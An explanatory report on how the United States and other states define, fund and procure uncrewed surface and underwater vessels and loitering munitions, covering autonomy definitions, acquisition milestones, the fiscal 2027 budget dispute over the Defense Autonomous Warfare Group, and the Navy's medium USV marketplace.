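# How states develop and buy uncrewed naval vessels and loitering munitions

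## What are these platforms, and how does a state buy a weapon?

Uncrewed naval vessels and loitering munitions are weapons, or carriers of weapons, that go into action with nobody aboard. An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship controlled by a distant operator, by software, or by both. An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is the submarine equivalent. A loitering munition is a flying weapon that can wait over an area, find a target or receive one from an operator, and then strike it, destroying itself. Much of the appeal of these weapons is that they need no cabins and put no lives aboard at risk. The rest comes from the war in Ukraine, where drones of all kinds now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

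A state usually acquires a new weapon by formally stating a need, then researching, testing and producing the weapon, and maintaining it for years. In the United States this process often takes more than a decade. Many programmes for uncrewed vessels and loitering munitions skip some of these steps.

### Surface vessels, submarines and loitering munitions

Uncrewed surface vessels range from speedboats to ships. The largest American ones are about the size of a large patrol craft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). Sea Hunter, a trimaran some 40 metres long that the US Navy uses for experiments out of San Diego, cost roughly $20 million to build. The Navy wants its successors, under a programme called Modular Attack Surface Craft, to cross oceans, stay out for weeks and carry weapons or sensors in containers. According to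 press reports quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the main weapon is expected to be a containerised four-cell launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Such vessels would carry extra missiles for the crewed fleet and spread them across more hulls, so an enemy would have more ships to find.

The smallest uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) are light enough for two people to carry. Crewed ships and submarines can launch larger ones, about the size of a torpedo. Extra-large UUVs leave from a pier and do work that a crewed submarine would otherwise do. Boeing's Orca, built for the US Navy, is about 26 metres long with its payload section, is designed to travel about 6,500 nautical miles and can carry around eight tonnes. Its first intended mission is laying mines. The first boats cost more than $100 million each. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged vehicle has to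 rely on its own software for long stretches, whatever its owner's policy on autonomy.

Loitering munitions are much smaller and cheaper, costing from thousands of dollars to the low hundreds of thousands. A soldier can launch the Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, from a tube. It weighs about 15 kilograms, flies for around 40 minutes, has a range of about 40 kilometres and carries an anti-armour warhead.

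Surface vessels can be reusable or expendable, and the difference affects how a state buys them. A large USV fires its missiles and returns to port to reload, so the navy is buying a ship, which needs berths, spare parts and engines that keep running with nobody aboard to repair them. Members of Congress worried for years about whether the engines could do this. An explosive boat such as Ukraine's Magura V5, which is 5.5 metres long, is itself the weapon. Its engine has to last for only one trip, and it makes sense to buy the boats in batches, like ammunition. The hull alone doesn't determine which kind a vessel is, since Ukraine has also put anti-aircraft missiles on Magura boats and shot down a helicopter with one.

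Among aerial weapons, people mostly confuse loitering munitions, cruise missiles and one-way attack drones. A cruise missile flies fast, usually under jet power, to a target chosen before launch, and it often costs more than a million dollars. A one-way attack drone does a similar job slowly and cheaply. Russia's Shahed-type drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each and mostly fly to coordinates that their crews enter before take-off. Russia uses the cheaper drones in much larger numbers. In October 2025, by CSIS's count, it sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles.

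A loitering munition can take off before anyone knows exactly where the target is, so it needs a sensor and either a data link to an operator or software that recognises targets. Some other weapons share these features. Recent Tomahawk missiles can circle and accept a new target in flight, and some Shahed-type drones now have cameras and radio links. A loitering munition differs from them because searching and waiting are part of its normal use.

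### From the Harpy onward

Loitering munitions began as weapons against air-defence radars. Crews had learned to switch off their radars when a fast anti-radar missile was approaching, which left the missile with nothing to home on. Israel's Harpy could instead circle and wait for the radar to come back on. The operator chose the area to search, and the Harpy found the radar itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) dates the Harpy's ability to detect, attack and destroy radar emitters to the early 1990s.

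Later designs gave the operator a role again. The Harop, from the same Israeli manufacturer, has a camera and a data link that let a person choose the target, and Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020. AeroVironment's Switchblade 300, which American troops used in Afghanistan in the early 2010s, is small enough to fit in a rucksack. Early versions of the larger Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target when the link failed, but according to Just Security, operators flew most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive.

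In 2021 a United Nations report on the war in Libya described attacks with the Turkish Kargu-2 on convoys and retreating fighters, made without a data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had chosen its own targets, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes. In February 2025 Russia sent into Ukraine the V2U, a munition that can reportedly find, select and strike a target without an operator. How far it does so is uncertain. CSIS calls it the closest anyone has come to full autonomy and says nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous weapon, but a few pages later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

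So these weapons have not moved steadily from human control to machine control. The oldest of them is arguably more autonomous than most of those that followed, probably because its task was so narrow. An air-defence radar broadcasts a distinctive signal that few other things on a battlefield resemble, while a truck is harder to distinguish.

### Remote control, supervision and autonomy

Whether the Harpy counts as autonomous depends on the definition, and there is no internationally agreed one. The usual reference is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ..."

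In the simplest arrangement, remote control, an operator who is not on the platform actively controls it. In a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the target, or a specific group of targets, and software may do nearly everything else, including finding and tracking potential targets, ranking those the operator has selected, timing the shot and homing in at the end. A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets on its own while an operator watches and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. Under the directive, it is still an autonomous weapon system even though the operator can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons matches the common phrases human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons, respectively.

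Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the directive depends partly on what a "specific target group" is. The directive's examples are a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla of ships, and its glossary expressly excludes a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank. The Harpy therefore seems to count as autonomous, because its operator sends it to hunt radars as a class and the weapon picks the individual radar. The Just Security article calls it only "arguably" autonomous and finds the directive unclear about how narrow a group must be, but the glossary is clearer than that about classes of target. The article's stronger example of ambiguity is a swarm that a brigade launches at one tank formation. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may then search for them one by one.

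A weapon's hardware does not determine its category of autonomy. Anduril, an American defence company founded in 2017, makes a family of drones called Altius that could plausibly carry out a whole attack without human help. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that a person still makes the final decision on each target. Used that way, the Altius is semi-autonomous by choice.

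Second, a ship's ability to steer itself is separate from the ability to select targets. Crossing the Pacific with no one at the helm does not make a ship an autonomous weapon system, and the directive does not cover unarmed platforms. Adding missiles makes the ship a weapon system, but it stays semi-autonomous as long as a person selects what the missiles hit. Companies and navies call both abilities "autonomy", so readers can learn very little about who picks the targets from the word in a contract announcement.

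These definitions date from January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. The category matters because some autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding.

### The ordinary procurement path

American procurement relies on three systems that have to work together, one to set requirements, one to allocate money, and one to develop and buy the equipment. An older Congressional Research Service overview describes the full sequence, most of which still holds.

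**Requirement.** The armed forces first have to state what the weapon must do. Until late 2025, a US service studied the gaps in its abilities, wrote a document to justify new equipment, and sent it to a council of senior officers from across the services for approval. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) ended that process. ("Department of War" is a second name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025.) Each service now sets its own requirements, with few exceptions, and the council ranks the problems the services share.

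The Pentagon prepares a budget request each year, and Congress decides what to appropriate. Development and production draw on different accounts, so a prototype can succeed and still have no money for production, a gap that people in the field call the "valley of death". The 2025 reform creates a reserve, starting with the fiscal 2027 budget, to fund some projects through this gap.

Before development starts, officials ask whether the problem needs new equipment or whether different training or tactics would do. They then compare the possible solutions. A decision called Milestone A opens the stage in which engineers mature the technology and companies build competing prototypes. Milestone B opens full engineering work, and the project normally becomes a programme of record at this point. The programme manager and the official in charge of the decision sign a baseline of cost, schedule and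 performance, and overseers then measure the programme against it.

**Test.** Developmental testing checks whether the design is mature and adequate. Operational testing then assesses whether the weapon is effective, suitable and able to survive in conditions close to real use. For major programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the programme's managers, approves the operational test plans.

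The production decision, Milestone C, allows low-rate production. The first units show whether the factory can build the weapon, and they also go back into testing. Major programmes usually start using procurement money only at this point, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on procurement. Full-rate production needs another approval, which requires enough operational testing and evidence that the manufacturer has its processes under control.

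**Fielding and support.** When units have enough of the weapon to begin using it, the service declares an initial operational capability. Maintenance, training and disposal follow, and can account for up to 70 percent of the weapon's lifetime cost. That figure fits a ship better than a munition kept in a storage tube.

One official, the milestone decision authority, rules on each milestone. For the most expensive programmes this has traditionally been the Pentagon's acquisition chief, and for smaller ones the head of a service or its acquisition executive. These offices are changing. The defence act for fiscal 2026 created "portfolio acquisition executives", according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a single direct-reporting portfolio manager for uncrewed systems.

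Major Pentagon weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO examined 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes. It expects the average to rise because several programmes have postponed intermediate milestones without moving the delivery date. GAO says the process is slow because the Pentagon fixes requirements at the outset, sets the baseline early, and develops hardware and software separately, one milestone after another. Programmes also begin with technology that is not ready. A specification fixed years earlier is a particular handicap for a weapon whose software has to keep up with enemy jamming.

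The 12-year figure is an average across programmes such as bombers and nuclear submarines, so it doesn't predict how long a 15-kilogram munition will take. It is more applicable to the naval programmes, and GAO's assessment includes the Orca and the Navy's medium USV.

German legislators vote on particular contracts, whereas American ones mostly vote on budget lines. One procurement office manages all armaments projects for the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, but individual contracts above €25 million go to parliament's budget committee for approval. Even quite ordinary purchases can exceed that threshold. The Bundestag's agenda (*Tagesordnung*) for the committee's 98th session, for example, lists an option on 25,000 sets of night-vision goggles. *Germany*, an article by Chomsky for Defence Industry Europe, counts 103 such approvals worth nearly €83 billion in a record year.

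### Faster routes

An urgent operational need is a request from commanders for something they lack in a current or imminent operation. The American pathway for such requests is meant to deliver in under two years, according to *What are the U.S. DoW acquisition pathways?*, the Canadian Commercial Corporation's guide for exporters.

An other transaction agreement is a type of American contract that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. It pays for prototypes and can lead to production without a new competition. The Navy chose this type of contract for the Modular Attack Surface Craft.

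A framework contract, common in Europe, sets the terms and a maximum value, but only part of that value is a firm order. The headline value can be many times what the state has committed to spend.

In co-development, a state and a company, or several states, share the cost of a design before there is a finished product to buy. Australia did this with Anduril for the Ghost Shark submarine.

The United States also has a "middle tier" for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, each meant to take less than five years. Programmes that start quickly this way do not always finish quickly. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and that some were ending without anything fit to field. GAO also reports that the Army has made three acquisition efforts in eight years for an augmented-reality infantry headset and has yet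 to get an operational capability.

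## Where does the money come from, and how firmly is it committed?

Public money for an American weapon goes through four stages: a request, an authorisation, an appropriation and a contract. News reports quote figures from all four, often without identifying the stage. For uncrewed weapons, figures from different stages can differ by tens of billions of dollars.

### From request to contract

The request is the president's proposal to Congress and is not binding. Congress then works on two separate laws. The yearly National Defense Authorization Act sets policy, approves programmes and sets how much each may receive, but it provides no money itself (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The money comes from an appropriations act. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December, is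 therefore a bill "to authorize appropriations", while in the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending bill (2026), sums "are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury".

Even then, the Pentagon has to obligate the money before any company has an order. Obligating money means making a legally binding promise to pay, usually by signing a contract.

A reconciliation law, by contrast, provides money directly, without an appropriations act, and the Senate can pass it by a simple majority. In budget documents, this money is called "mandatory" and money from the yearly appropriations acts is called "discretionary". The armed services committees write the defence part of a reconciliation law, so it bypasses the appropriations committees, which normally go through the Pentagon's budget line by line. Congress provided about $152 billion for defence this way in July 2025. According to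 the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), that law funded both broad purposes and particular weapons, but it lacked the usual statement tying each provision to a budget line.

The figures reported for the fiscal 2027 defence budget are all correct, but they measure different things. For that year, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration requested $1.15 trillion through the yearly process and another $350 billion through reconciliation. Journalists often add the two and report a $1.5 trillion defence budget, although no committee has approved the second part. *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* (Carter, 2026) applies the first figure to an act that authorises spending but does not provide the money. *House appropriators approve $1T defense bill, adopt 'War Department' renaming* (Breaking Defense, 2026) explains that the House's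 defence spending bill comes to a little under $1.1 trillion partly because military construction is in a separate bill.

### The $54.6 billion request

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a Pentagon office, set up in 2025, that tests uncrewed systems and the software that coordinates them. Some official documents call it the Defense Autonomous Working Group. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as probably the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

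That comparison exaggerates the growth, because the request also gathers existing work under a new heading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the money was for "all unmanned efforts" across buying, operating, training and maintenance. The year before, the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. The equivalent total for 2027 is roughly $75 billion. The department as a whole therefore still asked for four or five times as much as before, though the categories may not match exactly from one year to the next.

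The $75 billion combines the Group's request with a $21 billion request for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. The phrase "for drones" describes the total only loosely, because both requests include weapons for shooting drones down.

*Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks down $53.6 billion of the Group's request. Of this, $16.9 billion (32 percent) would go to buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion (27 percent) to defences against drones, and $13.5 billion (25 percent) to "contested logistics", which means supplying troops while an enemy attacks the supply lines. Another $4.5 billion would go to collaborative autonomy, the software that lets uncrewed systems work together, and $4.3 billion to institutions and staff.

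Of the $54.6 billion, $16.9 billion, or less than a third, is for buying uncrewed systems. Adding the collaborative software brings the share to 40 percent, and some of the logistics money may buy uncrewed supply craft, which would raise it further. Some of the $16.9 billion could go to surveillance and cargo drones rather than weapons. Dividing the full $54.6 billion by the price of a loitering munition would therefore give a number several times higher than the money will actually buy.

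The Group's request is also unusual because it is in the research budget. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, argued that this suits a technology that changes in weeks. He said the Pentagon can buy items with research money, but typically not a large lot of one thing. This makes sense for an office that tries out many designs, but it fits less well with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's promise in October of "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems this year and millions later.

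Hegseth made that promise while asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation. This is probably the same money as the $53.6 billion, rounded differently, because the Congressional Research Service's table lists $53.6 billion as the reconciliation part of the Group's request and only $1 billion as the yearly part. Oliverio treats the two figures as separate, so adding them would probably count the money twice. Oliverio also calls the $53.6 billion the Drone Dominance initiative, a name shared by a separate programme of about $1 billion for buying small drones in bulk.

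### What Congress has granted

As of early December 2026, Congress had granted none of the $53.6 billion. It had not yet appropriated the other $1 billion either.

| Stage | Amount for the Group | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 funding | $225.9 million | Received |
| 2027 request, yearly budget | $1 billion | Proposed in April 2026 |
| 2027 request, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | No law passed |
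| House authorisation bill | $1 billion | Passed the House in July |
| Senate committee's authorisation bill | $1 billion | Left committee in June |
| House committee's spending bill | $1 billion | Left committee in June |
| Senate committee's spending bill | $3 billion in additional money | Published in November |

The Senate Appropriations Committee has offered the most. Its bill, summarized in *Defense, 2027*, moves nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time money into the yearly budget and includes another $3 billion for the Group. If that $3 billion comes on top of the original $1 billion, the total would be about 7 percent of the request. The committee also spreads its drone money across the military services, so the Group would not necessarily control it.

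The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill includes $1 billion for the Group but would limit the Group's funds, along with Hegseth's travel budget, until the Pentagon hands over reports that earlier laws required. The House Appropriations Committee matched the $1 billion request for the Group and provided $1.4 billion for a separate task force that defends against small drones (*Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, 2026).

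None of the annual spending bills for 2027 had become law by the end of November. The government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally keeps agencies at their existing funding levels. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that the resolution would expire on 11 December and that another stopgap, lasting until February or March, was the most likely outcome. Negotiators still had no deal on 7 December, according to *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026). The Group will have to operate on roughly last year's $225.9 million unless a stopgap makes an exception for it.

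The $350 billion reconciliation package is unlikely to pass in full. President Trump and Hegseth renewed the call for it in November, but Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, called the full request a long shot. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen", according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026). He said any such bill would have to shrink to cover the defence budget shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran. Defense Daily reported that Senator Mitch McConnell, who introduced the Senate's spending bill, thought it "safe to conclude" that there would be no further reconciliation bill.

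A smaller package wouldn't necessarily help the Group. *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) describes a Republican plan with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions used against Iran. In early December the Pentagon's comptroller, Jules Hurst, put the cost of rebuilding the stockpile at $45 billion (Cohen, 2026, *BGOV Budget*). The Group would have to compete for that money with interceptors and cruise missiles, which American forces are short of now. Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon's chief technology officer has already said low-cost autonomous weapons may face "tradeoffs" if the reconciliation money doesn't arrive.

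The Navy's uncrewed vessels are less exposed to this risk, because the Pentagon put almost all of their money in the yearly request.

### The argument over one-time money

Hurst said the Pentagon wanted to use reconciliation to get a one-time increase in certain areas and "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds." The Group would have up to five years to commit its money but could do so in two. It would buy heavily at first and then slow down, so factories would stay open without producing more than the forces need.

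This flexibility is useful because an office that handled $225.9 million last year would struggle to spend 240 times as much quickly. The Pentagon ordinarily has two years to commit research money and three to commit procurement money. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, a commentary, argues that the Group lacks the contracting officers, lawyers and programme managers to spend the money in a year. With a short deadline, the Group might have to buy whatever was on sale, including designs that would soon be obsolete.

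Many of the critics support spending more on drones and object only to how the money is provided. The clearest example is the Senate Appropriations Committee, which argues in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that companies invest in factories when they expect orders every year, and that a single large payment doesn't give them that expectation. The committee called the administration's request for $43.4 billion in one-time money to start multiyear munitions contracts "at best, a contradiction in terms."

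The same committee points out that stopgap laws do not extend programmes funded through reconciliation. If the Group did get its $54.6 billion in 2027 and Congress then passed a stopgap for 2028, the stopgap would carry forward only the $1 billion. The Group could keep spending money it had already received, but it would have no source of replacement money. This matters more for expendable weapons than for ships, because a force has to replace the weapons it uses.

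Reconciliation has not been especially fast, either. The Pentagon had obligated only half of the 2025 money almost a year after Congress provided it, according to the Senate committee, which says ordinary appropriations move faster. That pace isn't obviously slow for money available over several years, but it weakens the administration's claim that reconciliation is a way to move quickly.

House appropriators object to how the money is overseen. Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the defence subcommittee, said the Pentagon took ten months to explain how it would spend the 2025 money, according to The Cipher Brief's *Congress Questions Pentagon Spending*. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, told Air Force officials to put their priorities in the base budget or in a supplemental request. The full committee, which Republicans control, called the use of two separate tracks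 "risky and uncoordinated." But it voted 32 to 27 against a Democratic amendment that would have put the 2025 money under the same oversight as ordinary appropriations, Breaking Defense reported.

The committee's best evidence concerns a crewed aircraft, the F-35. The Pentagon requested 32 of the fighters through the yearly budget and 53 through reconciliation. White House budget officials assumed savings from a multiyear contract that nobody had signed, and applied all of those savings to the yearly request. The committee calculated that the yearly money would buy only six jets. Radars and other components were each funded entirely through one request or the other, regardless of how many aircraft that request covered. If reconciliation fails, the Pentagon could be left with parts for aircraft it can't afford, or with aircraft that lack parts.

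Senate appropriators were also already warning in June against relying on reconciliation, calling it "a terrible risk" (Novelly, 2026). Without a reconciliation law, the Group's request shrinks from $54.6 billion to $1 billion, a loss of 98 percent.

### From Replicator to a new command

The Group inherited its task from Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023. Replicator was supposed to field thousands of "attritable" drones (cheap enough to lose) within 18 to 24 months, to counter China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, ran it. Its early choices included the Switchblade 600. By the August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems rather than thousands, according to press reports at the time.

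Defense One's commentary attributes Replicator's problems to both the drones and their funding. Some of the systems had persistent technical faults or were too expensive and slow to build in quantity, and others were unfinished or purely conceptual. The initiative also failed to obtain software that could command large swarms of different drones. It had no budget line of its own, so officials repeatedly had to move money from elsewhere, and members of Congress complained that they couldn't see what the drones would cost over their lifetimes. The Pentagon did request $500 million for Replicator in fiscal 2025, but that was less than a hundredth of what it later requested for the Group.

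The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to the Group. Hurst described the Group as a "pathfinder" that tests equipment with companies and gives them immediate feedback. He also said the military services would carry out many of the programmes themselves. So even if Congress had approved the whole $54.6 billion, much of it would have passed through the services.

At the start of July 2026, Hegseth added another layer of management by creating a portfolio manager for uncrewed systems, Williams reported. This official is responsible for both attack drones and the weapons that shoot down drones.

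In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed letting the Pentagon establish a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command, to be led by a four-star general, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced a similar Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Despite that headline, the command does not exist yet. Hegseth's target date is 1 October 2027, and a new combatant command needs legislation.

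Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". In the American system, the services recruit people and buy equipment, and combatant commands use them in operations. US Special Operations Command is the main exception, since it can also buy equipment for its own forces. Hegseth says he wants to "fuse procurement with operations", so that the people who fight with drones can get them changed quickly. The services may not welcome this, because they would lose some control over buying.

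A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, which is the latest successor to Replicator. Owen West and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the team and report directly to Hegseth. West took leave from directing the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that ran Replicator.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the team's schedule, which West and Strasiser issued on 30 November. They planned to consult Congress by the end of December on the command's powers to buy equipment, and to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the memo. He could probably assemble a headquarters this way, and perhaps pass some existing buying powers to it, but delegation would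 not give the command any new money.

If the command opens on schedule, responsibility for uncrewed weapons will have moved three times in about two years, each time closer to the defence secretary. Companies that want to sell to the Pentagon may understandably be unsure which office to approach.

### Loans and special budgets elsewhere

The European Union lends its members money for weapons through Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a programme that member governments adopted in May 2025. The European Commission can borrow up to €150 billion on the markets and lend it to them for up to 45 years. In September 2025 the Commission provisionally divided the full amount among 19 countries, allocating the largest share, about €43.7 billion, to Poland. Countries can use the loans to buy small drones and defences against them. They can also buy larger drones and naval vessels, under stricter rules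 on who controls the design. At least 65 percent of the value of the components must normally come from the EU, Ukraine or a few associated countries.

A country's share of SAFE is the most it can borrow. The government still has to sign a loan agreement and place contracts, and its taxpayers repay the loan. The €150 billion is firmer than the Group's $53.6 billion because the law behind it already exists, but it covers all kinds of equipment, so the total doesn't indicate how much will go to uncrewed weapons.

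Japan's plan, called SHIELD, is much smaller and more specific. It would defend the Japanese coast with large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. In December 2025 the cabinet approved about ¥100 billion (roughly $640 million) for it in the draft budget for fiscal 2026, out of just over ¥9 trillion for defence. The government wants the system working by March 2028. The money comes from the ordinary annual budget, so parliament must approve it each year, but no separate bill is needed.

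In November 2025 Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, proposed a special budget, separate from the yearly one, of NT$1.25 trillion (about US$40 billion) over eight years for air defence, missiles, uncrewed systems and other equipment. The government cannot spend any of it until the legislature, where opposition parties hold the majority, passes a special act. Those parties repeatedly kept the bill from going to committee in December 2025 and January 2026, arguing that the government had explained too little about what it would buy.

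## How does a prototype surface vessel become a fleet?

The US Navy has had a crewless ship at sea since 2016, and it placed its first large order for such ships in September 2026. In between, it planned one class of medium vessels and another of large ones, merged the two plans, and then cancelled the merged plan. It placed the 2026 order using a method that leaves out government-funded prototypes, which it had worked on for most of those years.

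### The prototypes and the 2020 contract

Sea Hunter, the 40-metre trimaran, began as a project of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon. DARPA wanted a vessel that could follow submarines for long periods. Leidos, a large defence contractor, built it and later a sister ship, Seahawk, which joined the Navy's experiments in 2021. Another Pentagon office ran a project called Overlord, which started by converting commercial supply ships to sail without crews. Overlord produced four vessels and ended in December 2021, after spending about $370 million over three years, according to a press report quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The Navy got the ships for free. The $370 million also paid for control software and other technology, so dividing it by four gives a poor estimate of the cost of building one ship.

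The prototype Ranger, one of the Overlord ships, fired a missile from a containerised launcher in 2021. In 2023 four of the prototypes crossed the Pacific for an exercise that lasted about five months. But they remained experimental, and the Navy had no class of vessels to follow them.

It had tried to start one in July 2020, when it gave L3 Technologies, part of the defence company L3Harris, a contract of about $35 million for a single medium prototype, with options to order up to eight more on agreed terms. Using every option would have brought the contract to about $281 million including support, or some $31 million for each of the nine vessels. L3 was due to finish its work on the first by the end of 2022.

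The Navy never ordered the other eight vessels. The Congressional Research Service reproduces passages from the Navy's fiscal 2026 budget request, which list Sea Hunter, Seahawk and a newer DARPA ship, but not L3's vessel, as the prototypes informing the Navy's next programme.

### Two programmes become one

Under the 2020 plan, medium vessels would mainly carry sensors, and a separate class of large vessels would carry missiles. Congress was wary of both and restricted purchases in the defence act for fiscal 2021. In 2025 the Navy merged the two classes into the Modular Attack Surface Craft. If sensors and missile launchers both come in standard shipping containers, the Navy can use the same hull for either job by swapping the containers.

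The Navy asked companies for ideas on 28 July 2025 and gave them two weeks to answer. It specified payload, range and speed and left the size and shape of the hull to the companies. The request described three versions:

| Version | Minimum payload | Speed and range |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Two 40-foot containers of 36.3 tonnes each | At least 25 knots for 2,500 nautical miles, carrying 25 tonnes |
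| High-capacity | Four 40-foot containers of 36.3 tonnes each | As fast and as far as practicable |
| Single-payload | One 20-foot container of 24 tonnes | As fast and as far as practicable |

The baseline vessel had to sustain 25 knots, fast enough to travel with warships, in moderate seas with waves of roughly one to two and a half metres. Its range of 2,500 nautical miles is a little more than the distance from California to Hawaii, but that figure assumes 25 tonnes on deck. Two full containers would weigh almost 73 tonnes, so a fully loaded vessel might not get as far.

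The Navy also wanted software that could avoid collisions in poor visibility and with the radar switched off, since radar emissions reveal a ship's position. It wanted the vessel to be able to continue its mission safely if it lost contact with its control station. It also wanted companies to be able to build and field a vessel within 18 months of a prototype award.

The Navy's wish list included, near the bottom, quarters for eight people for up to 14 days. Congress objected, and the defence act for fiscal 2026 barred the Navy from contracting for the first batch until it certified that the vessels would be purpose-built to operate without support systems for humans. Quarters make it easier to send technicians on early voyages, but they take up space and add to the cost.

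### The marketplace

On 26 March 2026 the Navy cancelled the Modular Attack Surface Craft programme and opened what it calls a marketplace for medium USVs. Rebecca Gassler, the official in charge of buying the Navy's robotic and autonomous systems, told reporters that the programme had been a "prototyping effort" and was no longer needed because enough mature vessels were now on the market. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy nixes MASC program, unveils new MUSV ‘marketplace’ amid Golden Fleet push*, companies had until 17 April to apply, the Navy would test their vessels over the summer, and each company that won an order would have to deliver its first production vessel in fiscal 2027.

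Companies applied with a business plan, a manufacturing plan, a test plan and a technical design. The Navy chose seven at the end of May: Birdon, Galliano Marine Services, HII (Huntington Ingalls Industries, the country's largest military shipbuilder), Leidos, PacMar Technologies, Saronic Technologies and Sea Machines. Each had to bring a vessel to sea trials largely at its own expense. A company that passed would receive $15 million and become eligible for production orders, according to Seapower's *U.S. Navy Announces Seven Companies Selected for MUSV Marketplace At-Sea Demonstrations*. The Navy could then place those orders without another competition.

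The $15 million is small compared with the cost of a ship, so the company's investment only makes sense if it might win an order. Saronic, a Texas company founded in 2022, was building three more hulls of its Marauder design while the first was entering trials in June, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026). It had no Navy production order for any of them. Only companies whose investors will wait for a return can do this, which favours the well funded.

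The Navy may also hire contractors to operate vessels. Gassler and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, the Navy's director of surface warfare, told a Senate subcommittee in April that they were considering this for both contractor-owned and government-owned vessels. Their statement, Gassler and Trinque (2026), *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, says that passing the trials can lead to service contracts as well as production contracts.

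### Sea trials and the order for 30

The trials evaluated how well each vessel perceived the ships and hazards around it, whether it followed the international collision regulations, and whether it could carry out a long mission. The collision regulations are hard for software to follow because which ship gives way depends on the kinds of ship involved and how they are approaching each other. For example, the software has to tell a trawler with its nets out from a cargo ship before it can determine which ship should turn.

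Saronic has published the most about its own trial. *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026) reports the company's account that Marauder went through more than 140 scenarios in eight days of continuous operation "without failure." Some required it to detect, track and follow other traffic without using active radar. Saronic says it used the same vessel throughout. This matters because the Navy had told companies to prepare for a test with a surrogate vessel, according to Military Times' *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out on MUSV* (2026). A trial on a surrogate can show that the navigation software works, but it provides little evidence about the engines of the ship the Navy will receive.

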